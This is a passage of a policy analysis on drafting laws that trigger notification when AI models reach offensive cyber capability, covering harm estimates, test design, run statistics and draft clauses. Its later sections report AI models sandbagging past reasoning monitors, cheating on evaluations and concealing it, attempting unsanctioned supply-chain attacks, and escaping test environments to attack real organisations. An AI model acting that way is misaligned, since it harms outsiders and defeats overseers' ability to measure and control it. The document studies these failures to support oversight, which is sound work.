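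The same calculation for ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion of added harm a year. This total varies greatly with the form of release.

| Form of release | Exposure compared with public API | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
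| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges differ by attacker, on the assumption that identity checks stop almost all low-skilled criminals but that a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

To keep added harm under $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent (1/67.9) of what public access allows. No developer in these sources reports a figure of this kind. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick a model into helping. Nobody can convert that rate into exposure, because an attacker can try again after a refusal and other safeguards may stop requests that the model accepts.

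The amount of the $1 billion threshold comes from the laws in California and New York, but California's figure refers to damage from a single incident. The model adds up a year of separate attacks, including phishing attacks valued at $10,000 each. Its $67.9 billion total therefore doesn't mean that any one attack would count as a catastrophe under those laws.

The inputs are also illustrative. Anterola and colleagues call them their own priors, starting assumptions that better evidence should replace. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage a year. That estimate has a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result scales in proportion to it. The exposure factors have no cited source.

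### Can such an estimate trigger a legal duty?

Most of the $67.9 billion has little to do with breaking into well-defended networks. About $49.7 billion comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms. If the model couldn't complete the simulated attack even once, the total would still be $49.9 billion. An expected-harm trigger set at $1 billion would therefore cover many models that help criminals write convincing messages but can't carry out an intrusion. That may be a good reason for a law on AI-assisted fraud, but an authority that wanted warning of offensive AI would receive too many irrelevant notices.

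Anterola and colleagues consider a related objection, that defenders also have AI and are strongest against these common attacks. They reply that even if defenders stopped all the added harm from such attacks, $18.25 billion would remain.

That reply depends heavily on the 60 per cent success rate. The paper also estimates the chance of a successful intrusion against a large company by multiplying the probabilities of its steps: getting in, running code, gaining privileges, moving to other machines, collecting data, getting it out and profiting from it. This gives 8.4 per cent, about a seventh of the figure it uses. The paper acknowledges the discrepancy but does not resolve it. The difference may be partly because The Last Ones gives every model the same way in, while the multiplication includes the chance of failing to get in. With 8.4 per cent, the remaining harm would fall from $18.25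 billion to about $2.8 billion. With the lowest estimate of cybercrime damage as well, it would be about $0.55 billion, below the line.

The total could also be too low. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts that AI makes possible, not to those criminals already make. If AI also raised the success rate of existing phishing attempts from 10 to 12 per cent, that would add $16 billion. Attempts could also grow more than assumed if a single operator ran many automated attacks.

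*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, argues, as Anterola and colleagues present it, that expected harm is the natural measure for misuse, but that estimates of it should inform where developers set capability thresholds rather than decide releases directly. This division makes sense for a law too. A legislature can debate an uncertain estimate when it chooses which ability should matter. A developer then has to determine only whether its model has that ability, and an error in the cybercrime statistics can't change the answer. Anterola and colleagues also propose a trigger that doesn't depend on their dollar figures.

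The estimate can also help decide what happens once a model crosses the threshold. On almost any assumptions, releasing its weights openly exposes more people to attack than giving a few vetted customers access. A drafter can therefore set stricter terms for wider releases without relying on the estimate's exact figures.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose a different way to estimate risk, using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what influences what, and the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that influence it. In their case study of phishing, the factors include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how far attackers can automate the infrastructure and how well countermeasures work. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates those that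 depend on it.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the method. Analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model greatly helps phishing. A model that does would pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 10 per cent of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it greatly helps phishing rises to

> (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

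After one pass, the analysts think the danger is likely rather than unlikely, but there is still a one-in-three chance that they are wrong. The published expected-harm calculation gives single totals and leaves this kind of uncertainty for later work. It also treats each kind of attack as separate, although criminals often use stolen passwords to deploy ransomware, a connection that a network can represent.

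The method still doesn't give a developer a yes or no, because someone has to decide whether the duty begins at 50 or 80 per cent, and the company and the authority could draw different networks from the same evidence. Jackson and colleagues offer it as a way to build thresholds, not as a finished threshold. An authority could use a network to review its capability threshold every year, but a company with a release date shouldn't have to settle a dispute over the network's structure before it knows whether to file.

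### Screen first, test later

A full cyber test needs skilled people and a lot of computing time, so it would be wasteful to require one for every model. A two-stage design uses a simpler screen to determine which developers must run the full test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using compute to identify models worth examining, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its general abilities have changed materially.

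Google similarly looks at features of new versions of its models, such as size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run a lighter version of its dangerous-capability tests before deciding whether a full assessment is necessary. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches that level.

A screen can miss a dangerous model, which then never gets the full test. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, ten of which can build working exploits, and a full test costs $200,000. Testing every model would cost $40 million. A strict screen that flags nine of the ten and 31 harmless models would cut the testing cost to $8 million but miss one dangerous model. A looser screen that flags all ten and 70 harmless models would bring the cost to $16 million. Since a positive result on the full test only requires the developer to give notice,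 the looser screen is probably worth the extra $8 million.

The Forum's design would miss a small model that is good only at writing exploits, because neither compute nor a comparison of general abilities would flag it. The screen should therefore include a short exploit-writing test. This test can be much easier than the full one, because it only has to identify weak models, not rank strong ones.

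Designation by an authority is most useful as a backstop to these stages. Officials can act on a tip, an incident or a newly discovered bypass that no formula anticipated. As the main trigger it would be as hard to predict as Executive Order 14409's secret threshold, and it works only if officials know that the model exists. A law could combine the parts like this:

> *Trigger clause:* A developer must run the screening test on any model that exceeds the compute threshold or was trained mainly on code. If the model passes, the developer must run the full test. The duty to notify begins when the model passes the full test or when the developer can no longer rule out that it would pass, whichever comes first. The authority may order either test for any other model and must give written reasons.

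Under this clause, Astra's developer would have had to give notice by August 7. The small exploit-writing model would get a screening test because its developer trained it mainly on code. A large model that programs badly would also get the screening test but would need no further testing.

The words "can no longer rule out" are a weakness in the clause. A developer that tests thoroughly will have doubts sooner than one that barely tests, so the careless developer could get the later deadline. To prevent this, the law has to specify how hard a developer must try to make its model succeed before the model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks the capability.

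## Specify the test that decides whether the threshold is crossed

A model's failure in a hacking test is weak evidence of safety if the testers stopped it early or gave it only a few attempts. Even a fair test covers only part of an intrusion, so a model can fail one kind of test and pass another. A law that bases a duty on "the full test" has to specify which test and how testers must run it.

### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

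In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either gets the flag or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses puzzles at four levels of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. Each puzzle tests particular skills in isolation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can follow a plan across twenty machines.

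Other tests give the model a known vulnerability and measure what the model can do with it. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and records how far the model gets with each, from crashing the program to running the attacker's commands (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It doesn't test finding the flaw or anything an intruder does after the exploit works. CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, can also test whether the model finds the flaw. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.5 without giving the model a description of the flaw or the application's source code.

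A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many steps. In most of the ranges considered here, the model starts with access to the network, so the break-in is not tested. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding defenders, and AISI plans to do so. One of OpenAI's range scenarios temporarily locks out a model that trips too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed it, while two earlier models failed.

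OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 look for new flaws in real, hardened software. The model ran research campaigns for several days and found credible leads, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. Searching real software is the most realistic test of vulnerability research, but it is hard to standardise because the software changes and someone has to verify each finding.

| Test | Finding a flaw | Writing an exploit | Getting into the network | Moving through it | Avoiding defenders |
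|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Yes, in a prepared target | Usually | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| ExploitBench | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| CVE-Bench without a description | Yes | Yes | Only the web application | No | No |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Yes, in a prepared network | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Research on real software | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Results for GPT-5.5 show why a good score on separate skills can mislead. The security company Irregular found that the model could solve every challenge that tested an individual skill, but only 7 of 11 longer scenarios, where its average success rate was 26 per cent. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes.

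The test should match the legal definition. ExploitBench closely fits a clause about exploiting known vulnerabilities, while a clause about complete intrusions needs a cyber range. A model such as Kimi K3 can fall short on ExploitBench and still complete an intrusion on a range, so a law meant to cover both abilities should use both tests and require notification if a model reaches the threshold on either one.

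### Results from The Last Ones

The Last Ones (TLO) has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a whole network of about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The weaknesses are common ones, such as unpatched software, bad configurations and reused passwords. AISI's standard limit is 100 million tokens per run.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs and finished none of them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs. AISI then received a version of the model saved later in its development. That version finished six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

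The published results for GPT-5.5 differ. OpenAI's April 23 system card reports one completion in ten attempts. AISI announced two on April 30, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's later post, which also covers the newer Mythos checkpoint, reports three. Anterola and colleagues use two but cite the system card page that reports one.

None of these sources explains why the number changed. AISI had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, one representative of the launch version and one that refused fewer requests, so the counts may come from different checkpoints. AISI may also have repeated or rescored the runs. A regulator would need to know the reason, because the three counts could lead to different legal results.

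| Model and result | Full completions | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, published April 23 | 1 of 10 | 0.25 to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, published April 30 | 2 of 10 | 2.5 to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI's later post | 3 of 10 | 6.7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 6.7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
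| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.25 to 45% |
| Best closed model by July 2026, unnamed | 7 of 10 | 35 to 93% |

The intervals are wide enough that a model with an unchanged success rate could have produced all three GPT-5.5 counts. Even the rise from three to six for Mythos Preview could be luck. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about 26 per cent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

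According to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed TLO by July, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, barely further than Opus 4.6, but it completed TLO once. A rule based on full completions would therefore treat the two models differently, even though their average progress is almost equal.

A result on one range is also weak evidence of how a model will perform on another. Opus 4.6 never finished TLO, but in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacker using the same model in a multi-agent harness took over both simulated networks when no defender opposed it. Both the networks and the harness differed from AISI's, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the attacker's success.

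### Budget, harness, refusals and scoring

Testers can make almost any model look weaker by allowing it fewer tokens. AISI limits some of its tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their ability. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with that limit, and all six without it.

On TLO, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. The sources disagree about whether performance keeps improving near the upper limit. AISI expected the first Mythos Preview checkpoint to improve further with more tokens, and Anterola and colleagues report no plateau. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer checkpoint levelled off before 100 million tokens, at an average that was high but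 short of full completion. Three of the other four models tested on TLO in that paper were still improving at the limit.

McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, to show what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do. A legal threshold still needs a single budget. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which ordinary criminals could afford as well as states. A drafter worried about states could justify a much larger budget.

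The harness can matter as much as the budget. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, such as replacing old parts of a long session with a summary, so their results are a lower bound on what the models can do. In the cyber tests, the harness gave the model feedback on whether it had completed the task. That seems fair, since a real attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 without it.

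The legal category depends on what a model can do with its safeguards off, so a refusal shouldn't count as a failure. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for their comparison. When CAISI's experts tested GPT-5.5, they used the launch version and, whenever it refused, switched to a version that refused less often.

Scoring can change the result even when testers use the same runs. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7 per cent of AISI's expert puzzles with one attempt and 90.5 per cent with five. On OpenAI's ranges, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would have an 81 per cent chance of passing. Kimi K3 never ran its own commands on ExploitBench, but it scored 32 per cent because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress.

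### A ladder of thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose graduated thresholds instead of a single one, ranging from assisted multi-step operations, through autonomous discovery of vulnerabilities, to autonomous intrusion into hardened targets.

A model crosses the lowest threshold when testers can distinguish its full-chain completion rate on TLO from zero. They must use 100 million tokens per run, a fixed harness and a number of runs chosen in advance. In the proposal, crossing this threshold triggers stronger safeguards, but a notification law could make it trigger a duty to notify. The argument for zero is that no model from before 2026 had completed TLO, so a first completion marks a real change. A threshold of 5 per cent would need its own justification.

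For discovery and exploitation, the paper suggests CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, but doesn't set a passing score. The best success rate on the benchmark was about 20 per cent. The paper calls for the full set of tasks because OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own harness, and that figure can't be compared with the 20 per cent result. According to the paper, AI agents have already crossed the discovery threshold for open-source software, where a system called TitanCA found 203 confirmed zero-days.

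The highest threshold is the least developed, because TLO's network is too poorly defended to show whether a model could break into a hardened one, and the paper names no other test for this. The lowest threshold is also an odd fit for "assisted" operations, since a model that completes TLO does so without help.

A single ladder would also be hard to write into law because, as the paper acknowledges, models improve at finding vulnerabilities and at developing exploits at different speeds. A separate test for each ability would avoid the need to rank the two.

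### What ten runs can prove

The proposal uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method for estimating a success rate from a small number of runs. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval is the true rate at which a result at least as good would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. For one success in ten runs, that rate *p* satisfies

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/10) = 0.0025

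The lower bound of 0.25 per cent is above zero, so the model crosses the threshold. One success in any number of runs puts the lower bound above zero, because a model that has completed the range once can't have a true rate of zero. The interval was meant to keep a single lucky run from deciding the matter, but it can't do that under this rule.

The number of runs determines how strict the rule is. A model with a true rate of 1 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs, and a 45 per cent chance in 59 runs.

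Failures prove much less than successes. Zero successes in ten runs gives an upper bound on the true success rate of 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 31 per cent. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4.6's success probability as below 5 per cent, but its ten failed runs can't establish that. They also list Claude Opus 4.5 with no completions in 15 runs, although AISI gave the model 100 million tokens in only five of them. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 52 per cent.

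| True completion rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | In 30 runs | In 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A model with a 10 per cent chance of taking over the network on each attempt would fail all ten runs of a ten-run test 35 per cent of the time, and the test would miss the capability. An attacker who can afford $85 a run could keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

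To rule out a true success rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent one-sided confidence, testers need at least 59 runs, which must all fail. A model with a 5 per cent success rate would fail all *n* runs with probability 0.95^*n*, and 59 is the smallest number of runs that brings this probability to 0.05 or below.

### Cost and the burden of proof

The extra runs are fairly cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

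| Model | 10 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $850 | $5,015 |
| GLM-5.2 | $460 | $2,714 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12 | $70 |

These figures exclude the cost of staff and of building and running the network, and newer models may cost more. With a budget of a billion tokens per run, 59 runs of Opus 4.6 would cost about $50,000 at the same price. That is still a small sum for a company that can train a frontier model, so token costs alone don't justify stopping at ten runs.

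The number of runs also affects who wins a dispute. Suppose the law covers models with a true completion rate above 5 per cent, and the authority has to prove this with 95 per cent one-sided confidence. In ten runs it would need three successes. Two would not be enough, because a model with a true rate of exactly 5 per cent would get two or more about 9 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 would be covered on AISI's latest count but not on either of the earlier ones. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would get three or more successes only 7 per cent of the time, so the authority would usually lose a case it should win.

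If the developer has to prove that the rate is below 5 per cent, it needs 59 failures in a row. If one run succeeds, it needs 92 failures in 93 runs. Developers of weak models would sometimes need the longer test, since a model with a true rate of 1 per cent has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs.

For a duty that only requires notice, it makes sense to put the burden on the developer. An unnecessary notice costs some paperwork, while a missed one leaves defenders without warning. If crossing the threshold also delayed a release, the case for making the authority prove a minimum rate would be stronger. A notification law could adopt this rule:

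> *Test clause:* A model passes the full test if it completes the range once. A developer may rule out a pass only if the model completes the range in none of 59 runs under the conditions in the technical annex, and the developer has no other credible evidence that the model has the ability.

The last condition covers cases such as Astra, where experts and early results gave OpenAI reason for concern before it had finished testing.

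The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the developer reports all of them. RAND observed one AI model using the progress that a different model had made on a target, so testers have to reset the network after each run. A developer could also repeat the whole test until it got a clean result. If the model's true success rate were 5 per cent, a developer who tried the 59-run test ten times would have about a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result. The law should require developers to register the test in advance and count every run.

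More runs on TLO make that estimate more precise but don't show how the model would do on a different network. An authority with money for more testing might learn more from a second range than from another hundred runs on the first.

### What the law or its annex must fix

The annex has to settle eight items. The sample entries are for a law that uses TLO or a similar range.

| Item | Sample entry | What can go wrong without it |
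|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The checkpoint that the developer plans to deploy, with a new test for any later checkpoint that is materially more capable | The developer tests an early, weaker version |
| Safeguards | Off, using a version with reduced refusals where necessary | A refusal counts as inability |
| Harness | A named public harness, plus the developer's own if it performs better | A poor harness hides the ability |
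| Budget | 100 million tokens per run, counting input, output and reasoning | The model runs out of tokens before it can finish |
| Run count | Up to 59, registered in advance, with a fresh network each time | The developer stops after ten failures or reports only a clean set |
| Scoring | Completion of all 32 steps, with the furthest step also recorded | Two testers score the same run differently |
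| Tester | The developer, with the authority entitled to observe or repeat the test | Nobody can check a disputed result |
| Decision rule | One completion starts the duty; 59 failures allow the developer to treat the model as below the threshold | The parties argue about what the results prove |

The entry for the tester assumes that developers can access the range. Anterola and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet independently replicated AISI's TLO results, and a company can't comply with a test it has no means of running. The authority would have to supply the range in a secure form or run the test itself for companies that lack the staff.

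The statute should contain the decision rule, because it determines who bears the risk of an error, and the requirement to switch safeguards off during the test, because it determines what kind of ability the law covers. The token budget, the harness and the choice of range can go in an annex that the authority may amend.

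## Guard against tests that mislead, cause harm or go out of date

A tester can follow the technical annex exactly and still get the wrong answer, because a model may score below its real ability or finish the task by taking a shortcut. Testing can also harm outsiders, as it did several times in 2026. Even a sound and safe test may stop being useful within months, because models improve faster than testers can build new ranges.

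### Why a model can look weaker than it is

In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with single sign-on, protected internal traffic and endpoint protection. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, but the median run took 42.6 hours. A tester who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least six of those successes as failures. The annex therefore needs a rule on run time as well as tokens.

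Even these results are a minimum, since AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

Safeguards can hide an ability completely. The version of Astra that OpenAI launched in September refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came from a test without those safeguards. A test of the launch version would mostly have measured how often it refuses.

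A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. When the evaluation group Apollo Research examined Astra in six simulated environments, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged, or scored badly on purpose, but sandbagging would be hard to detect. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases on one benchmark and none on another. The company concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

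More runs can't correct for sandbagging, because a model that consistently underperforms on purpose will fail 59 runs as easily as ten. An authority could instead compare the result with the model's general coding scores. If a model programs as well as covered models but fails every hacking task, the authority should examine the model before accepting the result.

### Why a model can look stronger than it is

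Zero Energy also had faults that made the attack easier. It ran automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials.

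Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. The same score could overstate the danger to a bank with analysts on duty all night and still be a fair warning for a small council.

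Irregular's FrontierCyber suite is a stricter test because it uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Gooding reports that Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

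Testers can make mistakes with real products too. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but investigators then found that the test copy lacked some of the released browser's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. If OpenAI had stopped at the first success, it would have overstated its result.

Contamination, where a model has already seen the test material in training, is harder to spot. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different known flaw that it recalled. It still ran its own commands, so a scorer that checked only the outcome would record a success. The result is good evidence that the model can exploit flaws it recalls, but weaker evidence that it can exploit one nobody has described before.

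Models also cheat on tests. AISI defines cheating as out-of-scope action that may make a model appear to have an ability it hasn't shown. Every model AISI checked for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning, so testers have to check what a model did as well as what it wrote.

### How a scoring rule can decide the legal result

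In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

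| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure.

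Suppose a law covered models with a time horizon above 50 hours. It would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring rule, but it would under either of the other two. If the authority also had to show that the lower end of the interval was above 50 hours, the 71-hour estimate would not be enough. The scoring rule and the burden of proof can therefore change whether the law covers a model, even when the model's ability stays the same.

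METR was measuring software work, but cheating is at least as serious a problem in hacking tests. Scoring a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success assumes that the evaluator knows whether the model could have finished honestly. In a hacking test, the cheating may also demonstrate the ability that the law is about. A model that breaks into the scoring server has exploited a computer system, while one that reads an answer left in an open folder has shown very little hacking ability.

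Cheating can also upset the 59-run rule. If a model fails 58 runs and cheats in the other, discarding that run leaves the developer just short of the proof it needs, because a model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would fail 58 runs in a row 5.1 per cent of the time. The annex could deal with this as follows:

> *Scoring clause:* If the model reaches the goal by a route that the task forbids, the run counts as neither a completion nor a failure. The tester must record the run, close the route and replace the run. If the model exploited a flaw in the test environment to reach the goal, the developer must treat this as evidence that the model may have the ability being tested. A developer that has replaced more than ten runs must not rely on the test to rule out a pass.

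The limit of ten is arbitrary, but without a limit a developer could keep replacing runs of a model that cheats every time. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the annex should specify those too.

A developer may also control what outside testers can publish. METR did its evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A notification law should let outside testers send their full findings to the authority without the developer's consent.

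### What AISI counted in the Astra simulations

In September, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its limits during a difficult hacking exercise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes simulated exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. A supply-chain attack targets software that the victim relies on, rather than the victim's own systems. The team had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. Other AI models simulated every response from the outside world, so Astra could not touch a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the activity, were off.

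Astra attempted a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios. A run counted if the model tried to deliver malicious code to a simulated open-source project outside the exercise, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it. Press accounts, including Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), describe these as completed attacks, which could suggest that all of them succeeded. Runs in which the model only researched a target, prepared code or created a false identity did not count. Some runs ended at those stages because the budget ran out, so Souly and colleagues regard the percentages as a lower bound.

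These figures measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Another model made up the replies, so the figures don't show whether the malicious code would have worked. They shouldn't trigger a duty to notify that is based on capability.

The results also depend heavily on the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the testers added a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. AISI had reported lower figures for the same model at its launch, which Gooding gives as 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not address internet access and 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. AISI made the simulation more realistic after early testing, which may explain part of the rise to 29.2 per cent.

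OpenAI's own test even produced the opposite ranking, with GPT-5.6 Sol going beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never doing so. In a change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Souly and colleagues consider simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have attacked partly because it had noticed that the environment was simulated. That explanation offers only limited reassurance, because other models have mistaken a real environment for a simulation and taken unauthorised actions there.

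### Tests that reached real systems

The simulations followed real incidents. The OpenAI agents that escaped from an evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face also entered another company, Modal Labs, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during its evaluations, after a configuration error left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet.

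In August, OpenAI reported a similar mistake at Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI models that should have had no internet access got into a live website with the same name as the exercise's made-up target.

AISI, a government tester, also had an incident when it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use that access. The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection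 and the disabled classifiers.

Meta and Google have also made disclosures, but press reports give less detail about them. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari lists a case involving Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google and Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by agents. That category covers more than hacking tests, so the list alone doesn't establish that Google's case began in one.

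Judging by the Astra simulations, better instructions would have helped AISI, but they can't replace a barrier. When AISI replayed its incident, Mythos 5 continued its attack even after it received information that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic's replays, all from one point in the transcript, produced the attack 83 per cent of the time with Mythos 5 and between 0 and 13 per cent of the time with three other models.

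### Containment has to be part of the law

A law that requires dangerous-capability tests with safeguards off will lead to many more of these tests, some at companies that have never run one. In AISI's incident, models acted against outsiders in about 8 per cent of runs. At that rate, a 59-run test would produce about five such runs. Most models would probably act this way less often, since one model took nearly all the actions and the conditions were unusually permissive. Still, a legislature that ordered the tests without setting containment standards would share responsibility for any damage.

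AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For Astra, OpenAI adopted isolated environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitors that can lead to an interruption. A statute could make the main measures compulsory:

> *Containment clause.* A person may run a test under this Act only in an environment that has no connection to the internet or to any system whose owner has not agreed to take part. The tester must check this before the first run and after every change to the environment. A person or system able to stop the run must monitor it throughout. If a model acts against an outside system, the tester must stop all related runs at once and inform the system's owner and the authority within 24 hours. This section binds public bodies.

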